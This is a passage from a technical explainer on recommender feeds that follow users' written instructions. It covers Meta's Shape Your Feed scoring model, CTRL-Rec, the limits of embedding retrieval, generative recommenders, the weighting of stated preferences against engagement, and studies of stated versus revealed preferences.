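The scoring model then scores the whole list of candidates in one pass. Xu and colleagues chose this method, which they call list-wise scoring, because scoring posts one by one would take too long. Their trained model takes 323 milliseconds. Posts that match an interest get positive scores, and posts that match a dislike get negative ones. The system removes posts that score below a threshold and combines the remaining match scores with engagement scores. It can also attach a short explanation to a post at the top of the feed, like "Because you asked for more bicycle repair".

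### Training the scoring model

Meta's engineers started from Llama 3 8B, one of the company's language models, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). To train it, they needed many examples of profiles and posts with the right answers attached, but people rarely give explicit feedback. So they had several larger models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-235B, judge whether each post matched a profile, and used the majority answer as the label. Llama 4 Maverick also wrote a short reason for each label, and the engineers trained the smaller model on these reasons too.

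Training on these labels is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model answers an example and is adjusted towards the correct answer. Xu and colleagues saved all explicit user feedback for the next stage, direct preference optimization. This stage uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Some pairs come from user actions, such as tapping "Show Less" or dismissing a post. The judges supply the rest, because there still isn't enough user feedback. Meta repeats this stage regularly as new feedback comes in.

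User actions are valuable training data because they come from the people the feed is for, but a "Show Less" tap is ambiguous in training too, just as it is in the feed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some dismissals are unintentional taps. A viewer who dismisses a repair video because they have already seen it could also teach the model that the video didn't match their interest in repair.

The judges agreed with human reviewers 96% of the time on a separate benchmark. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the benchmark's posts were matches, and the same is true of the trained model's results.

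### Why 95.8% accuracy is misleading

Xu and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,029 items that people had labeled with no input from the judge models. The model answered correctly on 95.8% of the items (accuracy). Of the items it labeled a match, 75.6% were true matches (precision), and it found 74.7% of all true matches (recall).

The paper doesn't list the counts behind these percentages, but simple arithmetic recovers them. Let m be the number of items that truly match. The model found 0.747m of them and missed 0.253m. A precision of 75.6% means 0.244/0.756, or about 0.323, false alarms for every match found, which comes to 0.241m. Misses and false alarms together are the 4.2% of answers that were wrong, or about 43 items:

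0.253m + 0.241m ≈ 43, so m ≈ 87

Only about 87 of the 1,029 items matched. The model found about 65 of them and missed 22, or about one in four. It also wrongly labeled about 21 others as matches, so about one in four of its "match" answers was wrong.

The accuracy looks much better because the other 942 items didn't match, and most of those are easy. A program that always answered "no match" would get all 942 right and score about 91.5%, but it would never find a bicycle repair video. The trained model is far more useful, yet its accuracy is only about four percentage points higher.

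Xu and colleagues tried the same items on three other models, none of which had received the special training. The same arithmetic gives approximate counts for these models.

| Model | Matches found | Matches missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 65 | 22 | 21 | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43 | 44 | 12 | 94.6% |
| Always "no match" | 0 | 87 | 0 | 91.5% |
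| Llama 3 8B | 43 | 44 | 90 | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33 | 54 | 390 | 56.9% |

The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy is only 1.2 points below the trained model's, yet it missed half of the matches. The untrained 8-billion model found just as many matches, but its accuracy is lower than that of the program that finds nothing. Training the 8-billion model raised the number of matches it found from 43 to 65 and cut its false alarms from 90 to 21, which is good evidence that the training worked. The test contained only 87 matches, though, so the trained model's recall is uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 65% to 83%.

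The other offline test measures how well the trained model reproduces labels from the judge models, which were also its teachers, so the human-labeled set is better evidence. The numbers are also a problem because the share of matching items, calculated from each row of results as above, differs from row to row.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of matches | Accuracy of always "no match" |
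| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Given a few examples, no training | 83.84% | 47.06% | 60.22% | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| Trained on judge labels | 98.21% | 78.20% | 74.86% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| Trained further on preference pairs | 98.85% | 79.16% | 79.41% | 2.8% | 97.2% |

If all three versions had been tested on the same items, the implied share would be the same each time. Xu and colleagues state that they kept the same evaluation distribution for both stages of training, so it is unclear why the share differs. The rise in accuracy from 83.84% to 98.21% isn't a fair measure of improvement, because the untrained version seems to have been tested on a set in which "no match" was right much less often. The gain in precision is more convincing, because false alarms usually outnumber correct matches more easily when matches are rare, so the trained versions had the harder task on that measure.

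Two smaller errors in the paper are reasons to be cautious about its decimals. The text gives the final model's accuracy on matching items as 74.9%, but the table gives 79.4%. Accuracy on matching items is the same as recall, which was 74.86% for the earlier version and 79.41% for the final model, so the text probably uses the earlier version's figure. The second error is in the final model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and must lie between them, but is reported as 79.51%, higher than both.

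Xu and colleagues also used the judge-labeled items to examine the production models that predict whether someone will tap "Show More" or "Show Less". They argue that these predictions barely distinguish posts that match a profile from posts that don't. That looks right for "Show Less", where the 90th percentile of the predictions was 0.208 for matching posts and 0.199 for the others. For "Show More", it was 0.289 for matching posts and 0.212 for the others. The first value is more than a third higher, a difference that is hard to call negligible. A better test would measure how often each model scores a matching post higher than a non-matching one.

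None of these results are reported separately for wanted and unwanted topics. If the model misses a match on "more bicycle repair", the viewer doesn't see a video they would have liked, whereas a missed match on "no racing" puts a race in their feed. Xu and colleagues report a single recall figure for the human-labeled set, so the 22 misses could be mostly on wanted topics or mostly on unwanted ones.

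## How can an instruction reach millions of posts at once?

A language model that reads posts alongside an instruction can judge only the posts that the retrieval step has already fetched. To bring in new material, the system has to apply the instruction to the entire collection of posts while the viewer waits.

CTRL-Rec, a method from Carroll and colleagues, makes one language model call per instruction, regardless of the number of posts. Asking the model about every post would be far too slow. With 10 million posts, one instruction would take 10 million calls. At 1,000 answers per second, that would take almost three hours, or about 116 days if 1,000 people wrote instructions at the same moment. Putting all the posts into one prompt doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a prompt would be too long for the model or too slow to process.

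| Posts in stock | People writing at once | Calls if the model judges every post | Calls with CTRL-Rec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 million | 1 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10 billion | 1,000 |

### Learning from a sample of answers

CTRL-Rec still relies on a large language model's judgments, but it collects them in advance and only for a sample of requests and items. It then trains a two-encoder model to reproduce those judgments, a technique called distillation.

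Carroll and colleagues built their version for films, using MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million ratings of some 87,000 films. The language model Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film, including its plot, themes, tone and likely audience, which gave the two-encoder model more information than a title would.

Next, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten kinds of requests on behalf of users sampled from the collection. The kinds included passing moods ("need something short"), permanent rules, comparisons ("like Blade Runner but comedic") and logical combinations ("Horror from 1990s BUT NOT zombies"). Another kind was for a change from recent recommendations, such as "more diverse than lately", which is hard to judge one film at a time.

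Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, then rated from 1 to 5 how well randomly chosen films matched each request. For the score, Carroll and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking the most likely rating. If the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the score is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2.

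This produced 220,000 training examples. Rating all 87,000 films directly would take 87,000 calls per request, so rating the whole training set took about as many calls as answering two and a half requests that way.

The two-encoder model learns this approximation:

v(u,i,r) ≈ f(u,r) · g(i)

The match score, v(u,i,r), estimates how satisfied person u would be with item i given request r. One network, f, turns the person and the request into an embedding, and another, g, turns the item's description into an embedding. The dot is the single multiplication that compares the two. Training adjusts both networks until their match scores are close to Llama's. Llama rated how well each film fitted the request, so a person's wider tastes enter mainly through the engagement score, which CTRL-Rec combines with the match score using a control weight.

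Like other two-encoder models, the system computes the item embeddings in advance, so for each new request it only has to compute f(u,r) once before the multiplications.

In the invented example below, each embedding has two numbers. The first stands roughly for practical advice and the second for excitement.

| Item | Stored embedding | Score for "calm repair videos" (0.8, −0.3) | Score for "exciting races" (−0.1, 0.9) |
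| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair tutorial | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Race highlights | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.19 | 0.80 |
| Roadside repair during a race | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The tutorial's score for the first request is 0.8 × 0.9 + (−0.3) × 0.1 = 0.69. The second request uses the same stored numbers, so the system needs only one new embedding.

Suppose Llama had rated the roadside repair a poor match for "calm repair videos". Training would then push down the video's score of 0.35. But changing the video's embedding would also change its score for "exciting races" and every other request, because each item has only one embedding, which is used for all requests.

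Comparing embeddings takes far less computation than having a language model judge each post directly. With 1,000 numbers per embedding, comparing one request with 10 million items takes 10 billion multiplications. A language model with 70 billion parameters performs about 70 billion for each word it reads, so judging a single post takes more computation than comparing the request with all 10 million items. For 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that their method would be at least 100 million times as efficient as direct scoring.

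### Turning one person's recommendations into another's

Carroll and colleagues tested how far text could move a set of recommendations. They picked two people at random from MovieLens and generated ten film recommendations for each from their past ratings. A simulated user started with the first person's recommendations and tried to get as close as possible to the second person's.

The first attempt used only filters for genre and decade, the controls available on the film site Letterboxd. A program counted the genres in the target list and added the most common ones to the filter one by one. It tried each combination alone and with each of the three most common decades, then kept the one whose results came closest to the target list. Real users don't have a target list to count from, so this is a hard baseline to beat.

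The second attempt added a written request. Gemini compared the current recommendations with the target list, wrote a request, looked at the new results and tried again, for up to three rounds. It did this starting from the best filter combination and from every smaller version of it, including no filters at all, because a filter for action films, say, might exclude a film that a well-written request would find.

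Carroll and colleagues measured the distance between two lists by averaging the embeddings of the films in each and comparing the averages. Filters alone closed most of the distance when the two lists started far apart. Adding text removed about 30% of the remaining distance for pairs that started close together and up to about 45% for pairs that started farther apart. For example, if filters had closed 70% of the distance, removing 45% of the remaining 30 points would bring the total closed to 83.5%.

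These figures are probably near the upper end of what text can do. Gemini was given the exact target films, while a real person may have only a vague idea of what they want. Carroll and colleagues also kept the best result from many attempts. A list of five war films and five romances may have nearly the same average as a list of ten wartime romances, so the researchers also counted how many films the two lists being compared had in common. That number generally rose too, but it fell for one group of distant pairs, and it was often zero.

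Testing on films also makes the task easier. Language models were probably trained on a lot of text about most MovieLens films, and Claude wrote its summaries from the titles alone. That can work for *Shrek*, but not for a repair video uploaded five minutes ago. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test truly new items, and suggest that other platforms use whatever descriptions they have. The tests also covered 87,000 films rather than billions of posts, and only a separate study with 19 Letterboxd users involved people's own wishes.

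Retrieval by embedding also has no built-in cutoff. For "Movies with a green ogre", CTRL-Rec returned *Shrek 2* and *Shrek*, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, none of which is about an ogre. MovieLens probably includes the other two *Shrek* films as well. This kind of search ranks whatever is in the catalogue, so a later step has to filter out results that aren't good enough to show.

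### What one embedding can't express

No request can rank certain combinations of items above all the others. Suppose four posts have these embeddings: bicycle repair (1, 0), touring (0, 1), baking (−1, 0) and gardening (0, −1). Someone asks for bicycle repair and baking, and each post's score is the dot product of its embedding with the request's embedding, (x, y). Repair scores x and baking scores −x, so at least one of them scores zero or less. Touring scores y and gardening scores −y, so at least one of them scores zero or more. Therefore, no request can rank both repair and baking above the other two posts.

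Adding a third number to each embedding solves the problem. If that number is 1 for repair and baking and −1 for the other two, the request (0, 0, 1) fetches exactly that pair.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out a minimum for the general case. If a search system must be able to fetch every possible set of k items from a stock of n, then

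d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

In this formula, each embedding is a list of d numbers, and C(n,k) is the number of sets of k items that can be chosen from n. The system must score every wanted item above every unwanted one by at least 2γ, and all embeddings have length 1. Each set needs its own request embedding, and a larger gap forces these embeddings further apart, so fewer of them fit in d dimensions. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, so for γ = 0.1, d must be at least log 4,950 / log 11 ≈ 3.55, which rounds up to 4.

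For sets of 1,000 items from a billion, the formula gives an embedding size of 6,177 numbers. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096, so this looks like a serious obstacle for feed rankers, which may fetch a thousand candidates at a time.

The 6,177 figure is much less alarming than it seems, because it assumes a γ of 0.1, which a later result shows is impossible for sets of 1,000 items. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the largest possible γ for sets of k items is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions the embeddings have. For 1,000 items, that is about 0.016.

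Bangachev and colleagues also showed that, with a gap near the achievable maximum, the required size grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For sets of 100 items, increasing the collection 1,000-fold, from a million items to a billion, makes the required size only about 1.75 times as large. This helps explain how embeddings with around 1,000 numbers can work for enormous collections. Both calculations also require every possible set to be reachable, including sets nobody is likely to ask for, such as one repair video with 99 unrelated clips.

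Embeddings can be much smaller if tiny gaps between scores are acceptable. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that embeddings of 2k + 1 numbers are enough to fetch any set of k items, so five numbers are enough for any pair.

### Why trained models still fail

Embedding models do much worse in practice than this geometry allows. Weller and colleagues built a test named LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles of invented people, with questions such as who likes Hawaiian pizza. Each of the 1,000 questions has two matching profiles, and together the questions cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. The leading embedding models had trouble placing even 20% of the matching profiles in their top 100 results.

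Weller and colleagues then kept only those 46 people. Even the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the right profiles in its top two. When the researchers adjusted the numbers in the embeddings directly, instead of having a model produce them from text, 12 numbers per embedding were enough to solve the task. The models they tested had at least 1,024 at full size, so embedding size can't explain the failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 profiles along with the questions, answered every question correctly.

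To find where embedding search fails, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, left the stored document embeddings unchanged and used the known answers to calculate a good embedding for each question. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these embeddings found at least 95% of the right documents. Trained models, which had to produce the embedding from the question's wording, rarely found more than half. In CTRL-Rec's terms, the stored g(i) would be good enough, but f(u,r) often produces the wrong embedding.

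The 95% figure may make the stored embeddings look better than they are. Someone who can adjust hundreds of numbers and knows the answers in advance can often separate two documents from all the others, even if the two have nothing meaningful in common. Still, the trained models clearly had trouble with new questions. On a reasoning benchmark, one large model found 98% of the right documents for questions it had trained on and about 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a different training method might narrow the gap.

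These tests are also stricter than most feed requests. LIMIT has two right answers per question, while someone who wants more bicycle repair videos might be happy with any 20 of the thousands available. If retrieval misses half of the suitable videos, that viewer may never notice. Missing suitable posts matters more for narrow requests, where few posts qualify.

### Requests with several conditions

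Requests quickly become narrow when they combine conditions. For example, someone might want posts about bicycles or motorcycles, but only those about repair or restoration. The table below counts how many of these four topics each post covers.

| Post | Vehicle topics | Work topics | Total | Conditions met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle repair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bicycles and motorcycles on a ferry | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
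| Furniture repair and restoration | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Only the first post meets both conditions, but all three have the same total. Giving vehicles more weight puts the ferry post first, and giving work more weight puts the furniture post first. No choice of weights on these four topics always puts the right posts on top. An embedding could include extra numbers for combinations such as "bicycle repair", but the number of combinations grows quickly.

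A multi-vector model handles this better by storing several embeddings for each post and each request, usually one for every word or part of a word. For each embedding in the request, it finds the best match in the post, then averages these matches. If one request embedding stands for "bicycles or motorcycles", a post gets credit for that condition only once, even if it covers both, so the bicycle repair post scores higher.

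In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that for one family of such requests, the size of a single embedding must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows no faster than the sixth power of that number.

They also tested the idea with invented shopping requests. Each request had seven to nine conditions, such as color, material and season, with several acceptable options for each. Only two of 50,000 products met all the conditions, and many others failed only one to three. Their fairest comparison used Jina Embeddings v4, a model that can produce either single-vector or multi-vector output. After they trained both kinds together, searches using the multi-vector output returned about twice as many of the right products in the top two results and 62% more in the top 100.

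Multi-vector models need much more storage, though. Jina's single embedding has 2,048 numbers, while its multi-vector output has 128 for each token (a word or part of a word). A 100-token description therefore takes 12,800 numbers, more than six times as many, and a large platform would have to store that for billions of posts.

Feed rankers can avoid some of these problems by splitting up a request. Meta's Shape Your Feed runs a background search when a person states a new interest, so no single embedding has to cover both bicycle repair and baking. Separate searches work well when a post can match any one of the interests. If a post must match several at once, or the person excludes something ("no racing"), the system still needs a filter or a model that reads the retrieved posts.

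### Models that generate recommendations directly

A generative recommender takes an instruction and produces the items to recommend, much as a language model produces words. It doesn't compare the request with stored embeddings. The OneRec Team at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, describes an open version in *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025).

The team gives each video a short sequence of codes, running from general to specific, so similar videos begin with the same codes. It adds these codes to a language model's vocabulary. The model reads an instruction and a record of the person's activity, then writes the codes of a video to recommend. If each sequence had three codes with 1,000 possible values each, the model could point to any of a billion videos in three steps.

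The OneRec Team also published RecIF-Bench, a set of eight tests based on about 120 million interactions by some 200,000 Kuaishou users. Two of the tests involve following instructions. In one, the model receives a description of a user and a written request, such as "something relaxing", and must predict which items the user clicked, liked or saved afterwards. In the other, it receives a viewing history and an action, such as liking or sharing, and must predict which videos the user will respond to in that way. Both tests check whether the right items appear among the model's top 32 suggestions, and one of the measures uses only the first suggestion.

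Neither test checks whether the recommendations fit the instruction. If someone asks for something relaxing and then likes a boxing clip, the boxing clip counts as a right answer. A model might therefore do fairly well by ignoring the request and predicting what the person usually likes. Running the test again without the written request would show how much the request improves the predictions. The second test resembles a normal instruction even less, because people write about what they want to see, not which button they will press. As the report describes them, neither test measures whether a model can follow "less" or "never".

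The OneRec Team reports that its models achieved the best results on all eight tests. This is evidence that the models predict behaviour well when they have text to work with, but it doesn't show that they follow people's instructions. Carroll and colleagues consider the approach too expensive and difficult to scale to very large collections, although the benchmark includes about 13 million short videos.

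Generative recommenders also make it harder to tell why an item appears. CTRL-Rec calculates a match score and an engagement score, and its operators can change their relative weight. OneRec's design feeds the instruction and the person's history into the same network, which has no separate setting for how much the instruction counts.

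## What happens when words and clicks disagree?

Someone who asks for "more bicycle repair, no racing" may have spent months watching races. The match score then favours a repair video, while the engagement score favours a racing video. Any system that keeps the two scores separate needs a rule for combining them.

### A weighted average

Meta's Shape Your Feed takes a weighted average. Xu and colleagues give this formula:

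final = a × match + (1 − a) × engagement

Here a is the control weight. When a is 0, the match score has no effect on the order, and when a is 1, the engagement score has none. The system also removes any post whose match score falls below a threshold. The scores for the five posts below are invented.

| Post | Engagement | Match | Final score at a = 0.3 | Final score at a = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
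| A: Race highlights | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| B: Bicycle touring diary | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| C: Short repair tutorial | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| D: Bread-baking video | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| E: Hour-long repair lesson | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

At a control weight of 0.3, the order is A, C, B, E, D. The race highlights still come first, although the viewer asked for no racing and the highlights have a match score of 0. The repair tutorial is 0.01 behind and takes the lead once the weight a exceeds about 0.31, because 0.9a + 0.5(1 − a) is then greater than 0.9(1 − a). Raising the weight from 0.30 to 0.32 would therefore turn an obvious failure into an apparent success for the viewer.

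At a weight of 0.7, the order is C, E, B, A, D. The races have dropped to fourth place, but they still rank above the bread video, which the viewer has nothing against, until the weight passes about 0.86. By then the feed opens with the hour-long lesson, which overtakes the short tutorial at 0.8 and which the viewer will probably scroll past.

A threshold of 0.05 removes the races at any control weight, but a threshold of 0.15 would also remove the bread video. Unwanted posts and unrelated posts both score low on the scale from 0 to 1, so a filter strict enough to remove unwanted posts can easily remove unrelated ones too.

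Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving posts that match a dislike a negative score. If the race highlights scored −1 instead of 0, their final score at a control weight of 0.3 would be 0.33, which would put them fourth even without a filter. A threshold slightly below zero would then remove the races and keep the bread. Xu and colleagues don't publish the control weight or the threshold that Meta used, so outsiders can't tell how heavily the system weights words relative to behaviour.

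### Why the same weight can mean different things

The same control weight can also have different effects, depending on how widely each score varies. Suppose the engagement scores in the table were ten times smaller, ranging from 0.01 to 0.09, which is realistic for the chance of a like. With the control weight still at 0.3, the order would become E, C, B, A, D. The hour-long lesson would move from fourth place to first, although neither the instruction nor the viewer's tastes had changed.

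Carroll and colleagues had a similar problem with CTRL-Rec. Combining the match and engagement scores directly gave worse results than ranking all the films by each score and combining their positions in the two lists. They suspect the scores had very different distributions, with more extreme values in one than the other. Positions are less sensitive to this, since dividing every engagement score by ten leaves the list in the same order.

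As in Bonsai, though, using positions discards the size of the differences. In the original example, combining positions at a weight of 0.3 gives the order A, B, C, E, D. The touring diary moves ahead of the repair tutorial, even though the tutorial matches the request far better (0.9 against 0.2).

For their study with Letterboxd users, Carroll and colleagues set the control weight to 0.995. They describe the method as an interpolation, so engagement presumably gets the remaining 0.005, and one place in the match list counts as much as 199 places in the engagement list. Past behaviour can still decide which of the better matches a person sees, because MovieLens has about 87,000 films and two good matches can be far apart in the engagement list. A film that is 1st for match and 40,000th for engagement gets 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 40,000, or about 201. A film that is 100th for match and 50th for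 engagement gets 99.75 and ranks higher, because the lower total wins.

Carroll and colleagues mention filtering by threshold and multiplying the scores as promising alternatives. In the example, multiplying match by engagement gives the order C, B, E, D, A, so the races come last without any control weight. But multiplication also pushes down everything the instruction doesn't cover, which for a request about bicycle repair is most of the feed.

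### Who sets the control weight?

The platform would normally choose the control weight, as it does the other weights in its scoring formula. Carroll and colleagues point out that the platform could easily let users choose it instead. Bonsai, the Bluesky feed builder, already does this through its presets.

If the platform uses an A/B test to decide, the result depends on what the test measures and how long it runs. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a daylong workshop where 18 people, including staff from seven major platforms, compared what their companies had learned. Tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, but the paper gives two examples of effects that took much longer to appear.

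YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months watch time had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite in an experiment, removing some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these people saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

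Neither experiment involved written instructions, but a high control weight could easily produce the same pattern of early losses and later gains. If it did, a two-week test would make a lower weight look better.

Measuring satisfaction instead of activity doesn't solve the problem, because satisfaction barely changes when the ranking does. In 2018, Facebook compared its new ranking, which favoured "meaningful social interactions", with the old one and found that the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. An internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A company would need a very large test to find the most satisfying control weight.

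The weight given to instructions can vary by subject. In 2021, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher because they were predicted to get comments and shares, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently from other content. A platform could similarly give instructions more weight on subjects where clicks are a poor guide.

### The case for words

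Researchers have argued for years that clicks are a poor guide to what people want. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) note that a system meant to help people become healthier or more culturally aware must predict what they should choose in the future, which their current choices can't show. They recommend that systems use what users say about the items they like and the control they want, as well as what users do.

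Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen accordingly. They assume that companies sell these pantries like any other appliance, so the maker gains nothing when the owner eats more. The pantry can still fail, because if the owner eats crisps absent-mindedly every evening, it will accurately predict this and stock more crisps. Learning from behaviour can therefore go wrong even when a company doesn't profit from attention. *The Inversion Problem* attributes this to predicting one thing while hoping for another, as when a recommender's designers predict clicks but hope to identify preferences.

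In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan mathematically model users whose choices in the moment can conflict with what they actually want, on a platform that sees only their engagement. In this model, users may have long sessions that do them very little good. The platform can also make changes that steadily raise engagement until people suddenly quit altogether.

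A much simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a viewer opens an app for one repair video, which is worth 5 points to her. After each video, she watches another on impulse with probability p, and each extra video leaves her 0.3 points worse off because of the time it takes. She watches 1/(1 − p) videos on average.

| Chance of watching another | Average videos per session | Value to the viewer |
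| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5 − 9 × 0.3 = 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5 − 19 × 0.3 = −0.7 |

The platform's engagement doubles, while the viewer goes from a modest gain to a loss. Once she notices, deleting the app makes sense, even though she also gives up the repair videos.

If each extra video were worth 0.1 points instead, the longer session would be worth 6.9 points, with the same number of videos watched. The mathematical model allows for both cases. More engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on how a platform changes its content, and engagement data alone may not show which. A written instruction gives the ranker evidence from outside the session.

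*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to opposing groups, which users said made them feel worse. This shows a conflict between engagement and people's opinions of individual posts, but it doesn't show that written instructions would have removed those posts.

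Some researchers see the issue as one of agency as well as accuracy. They think people should have a say in their feeds even when a prediction from their behaviour would be right. Carroll and colleagues argue that written controls could help people align their feeds with reflective or aspirational preferences that their history doesn't show. Their sources for this include a 2024 paper by Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*.

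### The case for behaviour

The main practical reason to keep behavioural signals is that people state only a small part of what they want. Carroll and colleagues make this point themselves, and designed CTRL-Rec to infer the rest from behaviour. The viewer who wrote about bicycle repair hasn't said whether she prefers her sister's holiday photos to a joke about cats. If the control weight were 1, the ranker would have little basis for ordering anything her instruction didn't cover.

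People may also ask for things they don't enjoy. Writing "long repair lessons" takes a few seconds, but watching one takes an hour, and the viewer may be describing the person she would like to be. If she skips every lesson, a ranker that keeps supplying them is following her words but making her evening less enjoyable. Supporters of stated preferences can answer that she may still want to be reminded of the goal, and that ten years of watching race highlights instead wouldn't prove she had given it up. The skipped videos are consistent with both explanations, so it would help to ask her.

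A third objection is that people change their minds, so an old instruction may no longer apply. But old clicks also go out of date, and an instruction is easier to find and delete than the effect of a thousand clicks. The next section covers how feeds drift after an instruction.

People can also write instructions on impulse. The argument for trusting their words assumes that they have thought about what they write, but someone who has just seen a horrible crash may type "no more cycling" and regret it a few days later. An instruction typed in irritation is no better a guide to someone's considered wishes than an irritated tap.

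Platforms can improve on clicks without asking users to write anything, by using other kinds of behaviour. Participants in the workshop reported that actions that take effort and intention, such as saving a post, following its author or writing a long comment, tend to be better signs that someone will keep using the platform than quick reactions are. In 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run.

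Cunningham and colleagues also found strong evidence that engagement ranking keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Supporters of behavioural ranking can argue that people who return day after day must be getting something they value.

That is a stronger argument than one based on clicks, because opening an app is usually a more deliberate choice than watching the next video. But the model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* includes people whose engagement keeps rising until the day they quit, so high use can hide a problem for some time. The comparison was also with chronological feeds, which are a low standard. It shows that engagement ranking holds attention better than sorting by date, but it didn't test feeds that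 follow written instructions.

The case for relying on behaviour is strongest for everything the person left out of the instruction and weakest for an exclusion like "no racing", since the viewer knows that she watches races and has asked the ranker to disregard it. Using a filter for exclusions and a moderate control weight for "more" would fit most of the arguments on both sides, provided that people can easily see and undo their exclusions.

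### A study of young adults and news

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) examined how Americans aged 18 to 24 deal with this conflict in news feeds. They combined a survey with hour-long interviews in late 2024, with a final sample of 20 people.

In the survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. Half of the posts came from reliable news outlets, fact-checkers or science publications, and half came from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan sources. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from the reliable sources but didn't engage with those sources significantly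 more.

The procedure probably made this gap look larger. The first task had an on-screen timer and instructions to act instinctively, while the coin task encouraged people to think. Comparing impulse with reflection is reasonable because the theory distinguishes between them, but ordinary scrolling may involve some of each.

Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality content in the first task and then gave that category one coin or less in the second. An even split of the ten coins across eight posts would be 1.25 each, so one coin is hardly a rejection. The researchers wanted to interview people who had a gap, so they left out the four who showed none. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is.

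In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. Participants described the values that should guide that person's feed, then built it from 15 posts and explained what they put first and what they threw out. They then compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by total engagement on Facebook.

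Kim and colleagues measured how similar the rankings were and found that participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds also had more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying, and one described the engagement feed as a "war zone".

The feeds built on participants' stated preferences had about as much political variety as the engagement feed, and several people made an effort to include both sides. One put Fox News and CNN next to each other. This is mildly reassuring, since some people worry that such feeds would show users only opinions they already hold. However, the researchers had deliberately stocked the collection with posts from across the political spectrum.

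Participants also had to trade one value against another. Eleven mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, and five mentioned entertainment. One hesitated over a post that seemed accurate but likely to inflame hostility between the parties. Another accepted some entertainment but objected to people "throwing insults back and forth". A single control weight can't express judgments like these, because the person wants both of the conflicting things, and both would be part of the match score.

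Four participants built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about keeping people on the site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. Their wishes were clear enough, and a model with information about source reliability could have helped them more than a manual control.

The study gives good evidence that young people can state values for a news feed and apply them to real posts, but weaker evidence about what they would want for themselves. Kim and colleagues used fictional people so that participants wouldn't feel judged on their own tastes, but people often choose more wholesome things for others than for themselves. The engagement feed wasn't personalised, so participants never compared their choices with a feed ranked for a particular user. They may also have liked their own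 feeds partly because they had made them.

Some participants themselves raised objections to stated preferences. One thought many people "don't have a strong preference", and another said users might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others.

### What platforms have learned from asking

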